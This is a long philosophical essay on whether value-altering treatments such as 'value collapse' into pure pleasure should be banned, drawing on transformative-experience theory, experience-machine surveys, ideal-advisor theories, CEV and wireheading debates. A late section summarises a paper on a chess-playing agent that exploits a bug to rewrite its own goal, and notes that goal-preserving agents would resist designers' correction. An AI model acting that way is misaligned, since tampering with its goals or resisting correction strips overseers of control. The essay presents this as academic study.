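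The result also depends on how the selves' ratings are put on a common scale. If Ana rated collapse at 0 and her collapsed self rated it at 10, the collapsed self would need a weight above 0.6 for the calculation to favor collapse. But if its pleasure were so intense that it should count as 100 on Ana's scale, any weight above 0.06 would be enough. Pettigrew proposes a method for putting different selves on one scale, but Paul doubts that anyone can make such comparisons meaningfully. She also objects that he treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. A further worry about collapse is that a clinic could make the calculation favor it by producing a self that rates it highly enough.

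### Learning to value something

Agnes Callard thinks that people often acquire values gradually, by working at coming to value something, and that it is therefore a mistake to look for a single moment of decision. She calls this gradual process aspiration. For example, someone who wants to appreciate wine starts out unable to taste what the experts taste. She understands part of her reason for learning now, but the rest will make sense only to the person she is trying to become. Callard calls such reasons proleptic.

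This account faces a puzzle that Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts from Galen Strawson. If my new values follow from my old ones, I have only worked out what I already was. If they don't, it is hard to see how the change is my own doing. Callard answers that the aspirant takes her standards from the later self. She tries to understand that self, gets things wrong, and improves. Teachers and lovers can help her, but they can't do the work for her.

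Ana could aspire to contemplation in this way. She might meditate badly for a year and slowly discover what the practice is for. The clinic could help, for example by making her calm enough to sit still. But if it installed the new values in an afternoon, she would have done none of the learning.

Collapse fits even less well. Ana already knows that pleasure is pleasant, so she has little to learn to appreciate. Her collapsed self would have no standards for her to try and fail to meet, and it would have no interest in her earlier attempts. She would pay technicians to make the change rather than work toward it herself.

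This doesn't show that collapse would be bad for her. Change 1 isn't aspiration either, and Ana doesn't have to earn her recovery from depression. Not everything people aspire to is worth having, since someone can work for years at becoming a snob. Callard's account is more useful for explaining how a change of values can be a person's own than for deciding which changes a law should allow.

### The experience machine

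Many people feel sure that they would refuse a life of artificial pleasure. The best-known evidence is a thought experiment in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) about a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, indistinguishable from real ones. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in, because they want to do things, not just seem to, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with a reality that nobody made. If they have good reason to refuse, something besides pleasure matters.

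People may prefer the life they have merely because it is the one they have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. Felipe De Brigard tested this explanation in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by asking people to imagine they were already inside the machine. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard gave 72 American undergraduates versions of this scenario that differed in what they learned about their real lives. Later surveys changed the machine itself.

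| Survey | What participants considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard (2010) | Leaving the machine, with no information about real life | 54% would leave |
| De Brigard (2010) | Leaving it for life in a maximum-security prison | 13% would leave |
| De Brigard (2010) | Leaving it for life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% would leave |
| Hindriks and Douven (2018) | Entering Nozick's machine | 29% would enter |
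| Hindriks and Douven (2018) | Taking a pill that alters experiences | 53% would take it |
| Hindriks and Douven (2018) | Taking a pill that improves abilities | 89% would take it |
| Inglis (2021) | A future in which a machine gives everyone pure pleasure | 5.3% thought it good |

About half the students in each group stayed, as one would expect if many people prefer the life they know. Nearly all of the students should have left if they cared about reality above all else, and nearly all of the Monaco group should have left if they cared only about pleasure. The groups were small, and if they were equal in size, the gap between 54 and 50 per cent is about one student.

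Dan Weijers also argued, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, that status quo bias best explains why people refuse Nozick's machine. In a 2014 paper, he tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had most of his enjoyment in the machine. Participants split fairly evenly on whether the machine or reality would be best for Boris from then on. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard added risk aversion to the explanation.

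People can prefer their existing life without being biased. *Experience machine experiments* reports Basil Smith's suggestion that people want to stay where their relationships are, which could be rational. A student who unplugs, for example, loses the mother she knows. Weijers replied in 2014 that De Brigard's results would still show some status quo bias after allowing for this, but it is hard to say how much.

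The surveys by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven also suggest that bias explains only part of people's reluctance. Swapping the machine for a pill nearly doubled acceptance, so the equipment had probably put some people off. But 89 per cent would take the pill that improved their abilities, which also changes the status quo. People seem quite willing to change themselves if they will still be living in the world afterwards. This is mildly encouraging for changes 1 and 2.

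None of these surveys tests change 4 properly. Nozick's machine gives its customers experiences that match their existing values, whereas Ana's collapse would change her values to fit her experiences. Kelly Inglis's pure-pleasure machine is closer, but she asked about plugging in the whole human race, which people might reject even if they would allow it for one desperate patient. Some philosophers prefer trained judgement to surveys, an argument that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls the expertise objection. Philosophers may well be better at noticing irrelevant details in a thought experiment, but they have no more experience of the machine than the people surveyed.

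### Two tests for bias

De Brigard presented the change as the status quo. The EA Forum's *Reversal test* distinguishes this method from two more precise tests that Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006.

The reversal test applies to people who think it would be bad to increase some quantity. If they also think it would be bad to reduce it, they should explain why the present level is best, and if they can't, we should suspect status quo bias. For example, supporters of a ban on change 2 think it would be bad to raise people's resting mood, but presumably they don't want to lower it either. They might say that more contented people would stop noticing danger or trying to improve things. That is the right kind of explanation, but they would also need evidence that today's average resting mood is the best level.

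In the double reversal test, something outside our control threatens to change a quantity, and we intervene to hold it steady. Suppose a pollutant in the water starts to lower everyone's mood, so a clinic gives people implants to compensate. Thirty years later the pollutant disappears. With the implants still running, people will be happier than anyone was before the pollution. Anyone who thinks the clinic should leave the implants in has a hard time explaining why it would have been wrong to raise people's mood in the first place.

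Both tests are much more favorable to a ban on change 4. The quantity here might be how much a person cares about things other than her own pleasure. Someone who opposes cutting it to nothing can accept an increase, so she doesn't need to claim that the present level is ideal. For the double test, suppose an infection makes people care about so many things that they lose sleep over strangers' trivial problems, and the clinic compensates with implants that narrow their concerns. If the infection then passed and the implants were about to leave people caring only about pleasure, most of us would want them removed. But the patients would want to keep them if we waited to ask until their values had collapsed. Unlike a rise in mood, collapse always leaves a person unable to answer the question.

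The best reply to the tests builds on Smith's point about relationships. People are attached to particular things, and a particular thing isn't a quantity that can be set too high or too low. A woman can refuse to exchange her brother for a kinder one without being mistaken about how kind a brother should ideally be. This is a good defence of a ban on changes 3 and 4, which would end Ana's attachment to her brother, but it doesn't support a ban on changes 1 and 2, which wouldn't affect that attachment.

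### If Ana can't tell, neither can the legislature

Paul's argument also applies to refusals, since someone who turns down a transformative experience doesn't know what they are missing. So if people can't judge in advance that collapse would be right for Ana, they can't judge that it would be wrong for her either. A legislator is in no better position to judge than Ana is, and knows less about her depression. Ignorance of what collapse is like therefore can't, by itself, support either a ban or a permission, though it doesn't follow that collapse is as likely to be right for her as wrong.

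However, Ana does know that she would never finish another translation, and that her brother would be visiting someone who didn't care whether he came. She also knows what ten more years of depression would be like. As before, these facts weigh against collapse if change 1 is available, and may favour it if nothing milder is.

Farbod Akhlaghi, by contrast, argues that we have a moral duty not to interfere when people choose transformative experiences in order to discover who they will become. On this view, a legislature would need more than its own doubts to stop Ana. But because the duty protects people's freedom to shape who they become, it applies more clearly to change 3 than to a change that would end her interest in shaping herself.

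A convincing argument that pleasure is the only good, or the approval of an idealised self, could also break the symmetry without anyone having to undergo the change. Some mistakes are harder to correct than others, which could justify caution but wouldn't show which choice was the mistake.

It might also help to ask people who had been collapsed and then restored. In the psychologist Joshua Greene's version of the experience machine, the company interrupts its clients every ten years and asks whether they want to go on. The clinic could likewise collapse volunteers for a year, then restore their old values but let them keep their memories. Unlike a collapsed patient, a restored volunteer could say that it had been a terrible idea. Her approval would therefore be evidence, although the clinic would have to make sure that she wasn't just craving more, as the woman with the dial seems to have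 done. Defenders of collapse could fairly complain that the volunteers' old values were bound to object to a lost year. But if most of the volunteers still asked to return after rejoining their families, that would be stronger evidence for the same reason.

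## Would approval by an idealised self show that the change is right?

No volunteers have come back from value collapse to describe it, but Ana could ask what her idealised self would want for her. According to an influential family of theories, which Rosati (1995) calls "Ideal Advisor" accounts, a person's good is what a fully informed version of herself, free of errors of reasoning, would want for her. If one of these theories is correct and Ana's advisor would approve of value collapse, then a ban on change 4 keeps something good from Ana, even if everyone else finds the change appalling.

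Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of these theories to two intuitions. The first is that a person's good must be connected to what moves her, or could move her. It would be strange if something were good for Ana but didn't move her at all, however well she understood it. The second is that people's motives often rest on ignorance. A man who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, wants to drink something that would kill him. Idealising his desires removes the mistake without telling him what to care about.

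### What the advisor wants, and for whom

In Richard Brandt's 1979 version, a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. A woman who has avoided dogs since one bit her at the age of four might lose her aversion this way. If she still disliked dogs afterwards, Brandt would count her dislike as rational.

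However, a fully informed person has different needs from an ignorant one. crazy88, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film. He would benefit from looking up when it starts, but his fully informed counterpart already knows the time and has no desire to look it up. Peter Railton's 1986 account avoids this problem by defining a person's good as what he would want himself to want if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. The informed counterpart would want the actual man, who doesn't know the time, to look it up.

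Ana's advisor may want one thing for herself and another for Ana. An advisor who thinks clearly presumably isn't depressed, so she has no use for change 1, but she would surely want Ana to have it. She would probably refuse to collapse her own values, because she would lose all her understanding, but she might think collapse is the best option available to a woman as ill as Ana. So we can't infer what wise people would recommend to Ana from evidence that they would turn down a life of pure pleasure for themselves.

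### The same question about everybody

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a collective version of the idealised self. A powerful AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would then act on those wishes where they agree. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, put CEV in the same family as Brandt's and Railton's theories. They like it partly because an AI that enforced today's values would stop moral progress. They also expect better information to end some disagreements. In their example, if one man wants to worship Jesus and another Allah, and both learn that neither exists, their wishes may converge.

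Muehlhauser and Helm leave open how far people's extrapolated values would converge, and nobody knows whether they would converge on the question of value collapse. If they didn't, CEV wouldn't settle whether collapse is good for people, though people who disagreed about that might still agree to let each other choose.

Yudkowsky wants a procedure that a computer could carry out, at least in principle. In a comment on crazy88's article, he points out that telling a chess program to make wise, well-informed moves is useless, whereas a definition of winning gives the programmer somewhere to start. Ideal-advisor theories appeal to him because they seem to offer a similar start. The AI models how a person makes decisions, replaces the false beliefs in the model with true ones, and runs it for longer, so that the man with the bleach, for example, puts down the glass.

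The procedure requires the AI to separate beliefs from values, which is easy in the bleach case. It is harder if the model of Ana comes to approve of collapse after briefly experiencing constant pleasure, because the approval could come from correcting a false belief about how good that pleasure is or from acquiring a new value.

### Can one mind compare all its possible lives?

An advisor has to compare the lives Ana could lead to say which is best for her. Rosati and the philosopher David Sobel both doubt that any single mind could do this. Sobel's 1994 argument, as crazy88 and the co-author present it, begins from the claims that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can leave a person unable to live another without prejudice. For example, a woman who enters a convent after thirty years as a professional gambler will not find out what convent life is like for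 the other nuns.

Sobel thinks amnesia is the most plausible way round this. The advisor lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all her memories at the end. But she would then remember each life from a very different standpoint from the one she had while living it. Remembering that she loved one husband, among several hundred, is not much like loving him. Recovering so many memories at once might also drive her mad. Stipulating that she stays sane wouldn't help, because any mind that could survive the process might be too unlike Ana's to speak for her.

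Murphy (1999) quotes the general point behind these worries, that the limitations removed by idealisation "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Ana loves her brother as she does partly because she has only one and neither of them will live for ever.

In a 2021 essay on idealised values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a fully informed advisor, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who recommends filling the world with light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. The advisor says this is a bit like happiness, but probably not conscious, and that there is no way to explain its appeal to him as he is now. It also assures him that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doesn't know whether to believe it. We would not decide whether to put down a sick dog by asking what the dog would want if it had a mind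 the size of a galaxy, and he wonders why the question should carry more authority when we ask it about people.

An advisor on this scale might also see Ana's life the way we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead. Sobel raised this objection against ideal-advisor theories in general, and it is especially strong against change 4. An advisor who saw nothing worth keeping in a human life would see no loss in collapse, and might recommend it to a contented woman with a loving family. Yudkowsky replies that the advisor reaches this verdict by judging lives against a reference point, a habit that makes people's preferences inconsistent and that a good procedure would have to remove anyway. That would help if the advisor's contempt came only from this kind of comparison, but it might not.

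Sobel's remaining objection is that Ana has many advisors, since her informed views at forty may conflict with those at sixty. crazy88 and the co-author answer this with a parliament, an idea they take from Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates versions of Ana who have developed in different ways, and lets them vote and trade. This combines their views without giving anyone amnesia. The two writers concede that the parliament doesn't clearly deal with the contemptuous advisor, and that no member could compare her own life with all the others. They also concede that if most of Ana's possible lives would drive her insane, a parliament chosen at random might be mostly insane. In their view, CEV can tolerate such flaws because it is only a way of finding out roughly what people value, whereas a theory that defines a person's good has to give the right answer every time.

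For a decision about collapse, though, the allocation of seats could determine the result. Collapsed versions of Ana would vote for pleasure, if they voted at all. Anyone who chooses how many of them to seat, whether none or a million, has already decided whether their opinion is worth anything.

### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch's objection of 2005 is more basic. Making sure your watch has a good battery is sensible because the time doesn't depend on your watch. If the correct time were whatever your watch showed, there would be nothing to improve. In the same way, if Ana's desires make things good for her, it is hard to see what is wrong with the desires she has. And if informed desires are better because they are a more reliable guide to what is good for her, then her desires don't create that good.

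In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) defends idealisation despite his earlier criticisms of it. Enoch suspects that philosophers idealise to get the answers they already wanted. Sobel finds this implausible, because nobody who wanted to rig a theory would choose a judge whose opinions are almost impossible to discover. He argues instead that a desire has authority only if the person understands what she desires. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we might have him clean his palate between flavours, make sure that he is equally hungry for each, and vary the order. These steps help ensure that he is responding to the ice cream itself, without assuming that there is a best flavour independent of his tastes.

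Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. A later essay, *Normative Reasons*, defends idealisation differently. It argues that ordinary talk about reasons assumes people can be wrong about their reasons, and that this is enough to motivate idealising without implying that reasons exist independently of everyone's responses.

Sobel's answer seems right as far as it goes, but it limits what an advisor's approval can prove. If Enoch is correct, the advisor's approval is at best evidence, and only as reliable as her ability to detect a truth nobody has yet identified. If Sobel is correct, her approval helps make the change good for Ana, but only if it comes from understanding the option and not from something else the process did to her. Unlike the man's lick of pistachio, which doesn't change what he wants from ice cream, a year of constant pleasure might well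 change what Ana wants from life.

### Does it help to know what wireheading feels like?

Kaj Sotala's LessWrong post *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* (2010) replied to a suggestion by Wei Dai, another participant, that a benevolent AI might tell us that we would want to be wireheads if we knew what it felt like. Sotala at first took him to mean that wireheads would want to remain wireheads, and later added a correction.

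Sotala answers that cruder argument with the difference between wanting and liking. A technician could wirehead a man so that he craved more, didn't care whether it continued, or even enjoyed every minute and wanted it to stop. Whether he wants it afterwards depends on how the technician wired him. Sotala then imagines an "anti-wirehead", whom somebody has rewired to feel excruciating pain and to want it to continue. If the pain lets up, he struggles to get it back. He wants to stay as he is, but nobody would conclude from this that he had been wrong to fear the operation.

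Sotala infers from this that people can be mistaken about what they will like but not about what they want. Other participants thought this went too far. One compared two men. The first refuses sushi, tries it under pressure and happily eats it from then on. The second is a vegetarian who is force-fed beef and likes it so much that he can't stop eating it, although it torments him. It seems natural to say that the first man was wrong not to want sushi and that the vegetarian was right not to want beef. Another reply was that the man who refused sushi had expected to dislike it. Someone who refuses wireheading usually expects to enjoy it enormously, so his refusal doesn't rest on that kind of error.

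The anti-wirehead case does not refute Wei Dai's own argument. He listed ways wants can change, and accepted changes that come from new evidence, from working out what one's beliefs imply, or from correcting an old error. He rejected changes that come from new errors or brain damage. He counted learning what wireheading feels like as new evidence. Applying the same rule to the anti-wirehead means asking whether you would want that life if you knew what the pain felt like, and you obviously would not. We get the wrong answer only if we ask the victim after the operation.

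Sotala replied by asking what sort of knowledge this would be. Everyone already knows in the abstract that wireheading would feel wonderful. Remembering the feeling is different from having it, so if the AI gave you the memory without any emotions or urges, it would be the same information in another format, and your preferences would not change. If the memory came with urges, it would change your preferences by making you crave wireheading.

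Wei Dai imagined that you pick a red ice cream over a blue one because you like red, and an AI tells you that you would choose the blue one if you knew how they tasted. Sotala agreed that he would switch, because he had wanted the tastier one from the start. But someone who wanted the tastiest ice cream that wasn't blue would not switch. Likewise, many people want the most enjoyable life that doesn't come from an electrode. Wei Dai also objected that knowing wireheading is the best feeling doesn't tell you how good it feels. Sotala conceded that knowing how good it feels might sway a few people.

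That concession allows Ana to choose collapse without caring any less about her brother. In the earlier weighted sum, relief (+5 for Ana and +5 for her brother) beat collapse (+10 and −6) by 7.5 to 7. Suppose she briefly tried constant pleasure and learned that it was worth +12 to her. Collapse would then score 12 − 3 = 9, and she would switch because her estimate had improved, not because she craved the pleasure. Sotala's dilemma leaves out this possibility.

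But suppose the taste taught her nothing about the pleasure and cut the weight she gives her brother from 0.5 to 0.1. Relief would score 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 and collapse would score 10 − 0.6 = 9.4. She would again come back asking for collapse, and might give the same reasons. To find out whether the taste had taught her about the pleasure or made her care less about her brother, we would have to ask what she would still give up for him.

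In practice a single experience may do both. Carlsmith describes people who spend time in a bliss-producing machine and come to regard it as the highest good because it rewards them so strongly. Travel and love also work by rewarding people, so he finds it hard to say whether the machine has distorted their values or shown them something. One test he considers is whether the same method would have persuaded them of anything. The clinic's current seems to fail this test, since a technician might make Ana devoted to a certain lamp by switching on the current whenever she looked at it. But Carlsmith notes that people also become attached to whichever town they grew up in, and we don't usually call that brainwashing.

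### Two orders, two verdicts

Suppose that Ana's idealised self tries out two lives, each for a simulated year. One is her life after change 1, and the other is the constant pleasure of change 4. After each year she recovers her ability to care about other things, so she can go on judging, but what she remembers affects how much pleasure counts for her. Let *p* be the weight she puts on pleasure and 1 − *p* the weight she puts on people and work. The relieved life offers 4 units of pleasure and 8 of people and work, and collapse offers 10 and 0:

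$$\text{relief} = 4p + 8(1-p) = 8 - 4p \qquad \text{collapse} = 10p$$

Collapse scores higher once *p* exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. She starts at 0.5, where relief scores 6 and collapse scores 5. Suppose a year of relief moves *p* halfway towards 0.2, and a year of constant pleasure moves it halfway towards 0.9.

| Order | *p* after one year | *p* after two years | Relief | Collapse | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
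| Relief, then pleasure | 0.35 | 0.625 | 5.5 | 6.25 | Collapse |
| Pleasure, then relief | 0.70 | 0.45 | 6.2 | 4.5 | Relief |

Both versions of her have had the same experiences and know the same facts, and neither has made an error of reasoning. Even if she kept alternating for a thousand years, *p* would end up moving between about 0.67 after each year of pleasure and 0.43 after each year of relief, and she would still change her mind every year.

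Sobel's ice-cream testers would vary the order and average the results. The average of the two final weights is about 0.54, which favours relief. But if the pleasure were strong enough to pull *p* halfway towards 1 instead of halfway towards 0.9, the average would be 0.575, which narrowly favours collapse. A clinic that wanted that answer could therefore get it by increasing the current.

The numbers are invented, and the only thing I have assumed about real minds is that experience can change what counts for them. Even so, the example suggests a useful check. Someone who updates correctly on two pieces of evidence reaches the same conclusion whichever comes first. If Ana's verdict depends on the order, then at least one of the experiences affected her in some way other than by giving her evidence.

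Carlsmith calls this problem indeterminacy. Real people's values already develop by accident. A man might start reading Seneca, for example, because he fell in love with a woman who admires the Stoics. A participant in the LessWrong thread predicted that if CEV took every possible order of learning into account, the results would vary too widely to be useful. Another wasn't bothered, because he only wanted an outcome that was "nice and tolerable". Carlsmith has some sympathy with this. Hardly any of his idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so he can be confident that it would be a mistake. By the same reasoning, nearly all of Ana's idealised selves would approve of relief, but they might well disagree about collapse.

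### Who chooses the advisor?

If different ways of idealising Ana give different answers, somebody has to choose which way to use. She could choose herself, but she may be torn or choose badly, for instance by trusting a method that never lets her learn an unwelcome fact. Leaving the choice to her idealised self would be circular, because what that self would choose depends on how we idealise her. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best system.

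Requiring the idealised self to approve of the method that produced it would be far too easy a test. As Carlsmith points out, anyone who could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips could probably also get you to regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. If a method let Ana's values collapse along the way, she would never complain about how it produced its verdict.

Smaller steps look safer because Ana could approve each one before taking it, but every approval after the first would come from someone whom the previous step had altered. One participant in the LessWrong dispute used small steps to argue against Sotala. Most people, the participant argued, would welcome a slight improvement in how they feel, then another, until they were just short of total wireheading and saw clearly that it was the way to go. On this view, a person who refuses it from the outset is merely neurotic.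 But even if Ana could reach collapse without ever refusing a step, that wouldn't show that she should, just as a drinker's willingness to have each next glass doesn't show that he should finish the bottle.

Carlsmith's last worry, about passivity, would remain even if every method gave the same answer. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, as though he would then have to accept Voldemort's values. Carlsmith thinks the friend could simply refuse. What the friend would want under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it. Someone who always defers to an idealised self never makes up his own mind, and the idealised self can't help him, because it too has to make up its mind at some point. Carlsmith prefers to treat idealised selves as ordinary advisors,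 and he trusts them less as they become more alien.

This leaves it unclear how a choice that isn't right or wrong by any standard can be more than arbitrary, and Carlsmith admits he has no worked-out reply. Such a choice would also be difficult for Ana, who can hardly decide to get dressed on a bad day. But if Carlsmith is right, an idealised self's approval would not oblige her to collapse her values, or show on its own that a ban had harmed her. Its disapproval would be equally inconclusive as a reason for the ban.

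### Whose approval is evidence?

The table gives the likely opinions of three versions of Ana. The middle column is guesswork, since nobody can ask her idealised self anything.

| Change | Ana now | Ana idealised | Ana afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Relief of suffering | Approves | Approves, on almost any method | Approves, but could object |
| 2. Higher baseline mood | Probably approves | Probably approves, unless she thinks contentment would dull her judgement | Probably approves, but could object |
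| 3. New values | Disapproves | Depends on what she has tried, and in what order | Usually approves, because the clinic gave her the values she judges by |
| 4. Value collapse | Disapproves if relief is available | Depends on whether she has tried the pleasure, and what it did to her | Never objects |

Change 1 has the most convincing pattern of approval. All three versions of Ana approve, and the treatment can't have caused the first two to approve, because neither has had it. The approvals aren't fully independent, since they come from versions of the same woman, but an error that misled all three would have to be unusual. The pattern for Change 2 is nearly as convincing, although a happier Ana might overlook a real loss.

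Ana's approval after change 3 is weak evidence that the change was right if she would have been just as pleased with a passion for stamp collecting. Her disapproval would be strong evidence against it, because if she still wished she could have her brother back after the clinic had given her a love of contemplation, that wish would be hard to explain away.

The difficult case is one where Ana's idealised self approves of a change that Ana rejects. We would then want to know what changed the idealised self's mind. If it was a fact that can be put into words, we can tell Ana, and if she then approves too, the argument no longer depends on an imaginary person. If the idealised self can say only that Ana would understand once she had felt it, we need to know whether the feeling made her estimate more accurate or changed how much she values different things.

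As before, even a million satisfied customers are no evidence that change 4 is right. It would be impressive if idealised versions of Ana agreed that she should collapse her values, even though they still loved her brother as much as she does and had tried the options in different orders, with some never trying the pleasure. But no one can run that test. The second premise of the case against a ban, that idealised humans might endorse value collapse, therefore remains only a possibility, as does the opposite claim that they would refuse.

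## What reason is there to keep the values people have now?

Ana can't consult an idealised self, but she has values now, and several philosophers and AI researchers think such values deserve protection. Their arguments give her some good reasons to turn down changes 3 and 4. Most of these arguments are weaker when used to support a ban, which would also stop people who want those changes.

### Judging the future by today's goals

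In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that nearly any intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still pursues it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a certain way.

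Their example is an artificial agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It discovers a bug that lets it rewrite its own goal, so that every situation gets the top score of 1. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it adds up future scores:

$$\text{hedonistic: } \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u_{k+1} \qquad\qquad \text{realistic: } \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u_{t}$$

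Here *u* is the function that scores a situation, *t* is the present moment, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later scores count for less. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the goal it will have then. A realistic agent scores every moment by the goal it has now, and predicts that its future self will act on the new goal.

Suppose that γ is 0.9, so a steady score of *u* is worth 10*u* in total. If the agent averages 0.6 when it plays properly, carrying on is worth 6. A hedonistic agent expects to score 1 at every step after the rewrite, which is worth 10, so it goes ahead. A realistic agent foresees that its future self will have no reason to play well. If careless play averages 0.1 by the old scoring, the rewrite is worth only 1, so the realistic agent declines.

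Everitt and colleagues prove that, for a hedonistic agent, rewriting its goal this way scores at least as high as any other plan. They also prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing well will make only harmless changes to itself. A third kind, the "ignorant" agent, judges by its current goal but assumes that changing itself won't change how it behaves. It is indifferent to rewriting its goal and may damage itself by accident. They use "wireheading" only for tampering with the incoming reward, and the chess agent's behavior is closer to value collapse.

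People resemble all three agents at different times. A man who tries heroin on Saturday, assuming he will want the same things on Monday, is ignorant in this sense. Someone who moves to a town she dislikes because she expects to grow fond of it is partly hedonistic. Ana is realistic when she refuses, for her brother's sake, to collapse her values.

Roger Dearnaley, an AI engineer who writes on LessWrong, doubts that people guard their goals as a realistic agent would. He points out that people pay hundreds of dollars a month for drugs such as Ozempic, which make them want less food, and that many Christians want to become better Christians, which is a desire to have different desires. One commenter replied that dieters are only giving up a means to an end. The commenter thinks learning more about the world should change only what we want as a means, never what we want for its own sake, and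 that we can tell the two apart by asking ourselves why we want something. Dearnaley answered that many wants don't divide so neatly, since a person may eat to live, live to eat, or do a bit of both. Ana's love of novels is similarly hard to classify, because they are her living and her company, and she also likes them for their own sake.

The proof is also limited to agents whose goals don't refer to their own make-up. Ana's goal of no longer being depressed does refer to hers, so her current values can give her excellent reasons to alter herself.

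The proof also doesn't show that a goal is worth keeping. Everitt and colleagues measure success by the original goal, and concede that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by this measure. They warn that such an agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly chosen goal, and might even stop itself from learning. A bigot who avoids foreigners in case he comes to like them is realistic in this sense, because he judges the change by the values he has now.

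Goal preservation therefore gives Ana a reason to refuse changes that conflict with her present values. It gives other people a reason to stop her only when her present values serve their goals. Her brother has such a reason because he would lose a sister, but he would be protecting his own goals, not hers. The same reasoning could also give him a reason to have the clinic change her values so that she visits him more often.

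### Could losing one value ruin everything?

Goal preservation would protect any goal, including a wish to count blades of grass. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that human values in particular have many parts, and that losing just one can, in some cases, leave the future almost worthless. One of these parts is boredom. A mind that shared nearly all human values but didn't mind repetition might find the best experience available and replay it forever. Another mind might want the feelings that people enjoy without caring what those feelings are about, so it might be satisfied with feeling that it had helped a friend who didn't exist.

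Yudkowsky argues that the human dislike of repetition is a product of our evolution, and that most possible minds would explore only as much as was useful and then stick with the best thing they had found. He is answering an objection he expects from some readers, that any sufficiently clever mind would see that endless repetition is pointless. The missing value would not come back by itself either, since nothing would be left that wanted it back. In change 4, Ana would lose both boredom and her concern for real friends.

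Nobody has proved that value is fragile in general. The closest thing to a proof, as Carlsmith reconstructs it, is that two sets of values can agree about ordinary situations but disagree wildly about extreme ones. For example, utilitarians who want to maximize happiness give much the same advice about charity as those who want to minimize suffering, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second would empty it of life.

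Carlsmith points out that this reasoning applies to people as well as machines. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of repeated bliss, or of life in experience machines, and Yudkowsky would apparently have to regard their values as ruinous. If small differences in values are enough to ruin the future, he couldn't trust even his own future self, who might read a book or fall in love and change slightly. Only Yudkowsky as he is now could safely rule the universe. Yudkowsky doesn't believe that, but anyone who rejects it has to explain how much difference is too much.

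How the parts of a good life combine also matters. Suppose there are just three parts: pleasure, variety and contact with reality, each scored from 0 to 10.

| Ana's life | Pleasure | Variety | Contact with reality | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her worst years | 0 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| After relief (change 1) | 6 | 6 | 9 | 21 | 324 |
| After collapse (change 4) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

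If we add the scores, collapse is worse than relief but still worth something. Yudkowsky's claim is more like multiplying them, so that a single zero makes the total zero. By that measure, Ana's worst years are also worth nothing, because they contained no pleasure. If value is fragile in this way, she needs relief from her depression as badly as she needs protection from collapse.

But Yudkowsky was writing about the whole future, which one patient's collapse wouldn't threaten. Other people would go on getting bored and making discoveries. His argument is a good reason to forbid a change that would reach everybody, such as a drug in the water supply. It also gives Ana a reason to refuse change 4 if she agrees with him about what makes a life good, but if she disagrees, it is a poor reason to stop her.

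### Keeping what already exists

Ana might think her values are nothing special and still want to keep them. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a kind of conservatism that would support her. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) argues for a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* gives his reasons. A thing may matter because of its relationship to particular people, or as the particular thing it is, and we should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape them.

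*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel 2015) illustrates the idea with the Book of Job. God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Job still has reason to wish that the first ones had lived, however delightful the new ones are. Like the woman who wouldn't exchange her brother for a kinder one, he needn't be showing status quo bias. One could object that love distorts our preferences in a way that is fortunate but not strictly rational, though few people would want to be rid of that distortion.

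Cohen's principle gives Ana a reason to keep loving her brother, even if contemplation would be a somewhat better thing to love. The principle doesn't count against change 1, because it protects only what is valuable, and depression isn't. The idea of accepting things as given doesn't count against change 1 either. Nebel allows that people may have some reason to accept their given natures, but he thinks this attitude can become excessive. It would surely be excessive for a doctor to recommend it to Ana after forty years.

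Cohen's principle favours whatever valuable thing exists now, which is a problem once a change has happened. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, imagines that All Souls, Cohen's Oxford college, starts hosting kindergarten birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label. If we could reverse this straight away, a conservative would surely want to, yet the principle gives us some reason to keep the label. In the same way, it would protect Ana's love of novels until the clinic carried out change 3, and her love of contemplation from then on.

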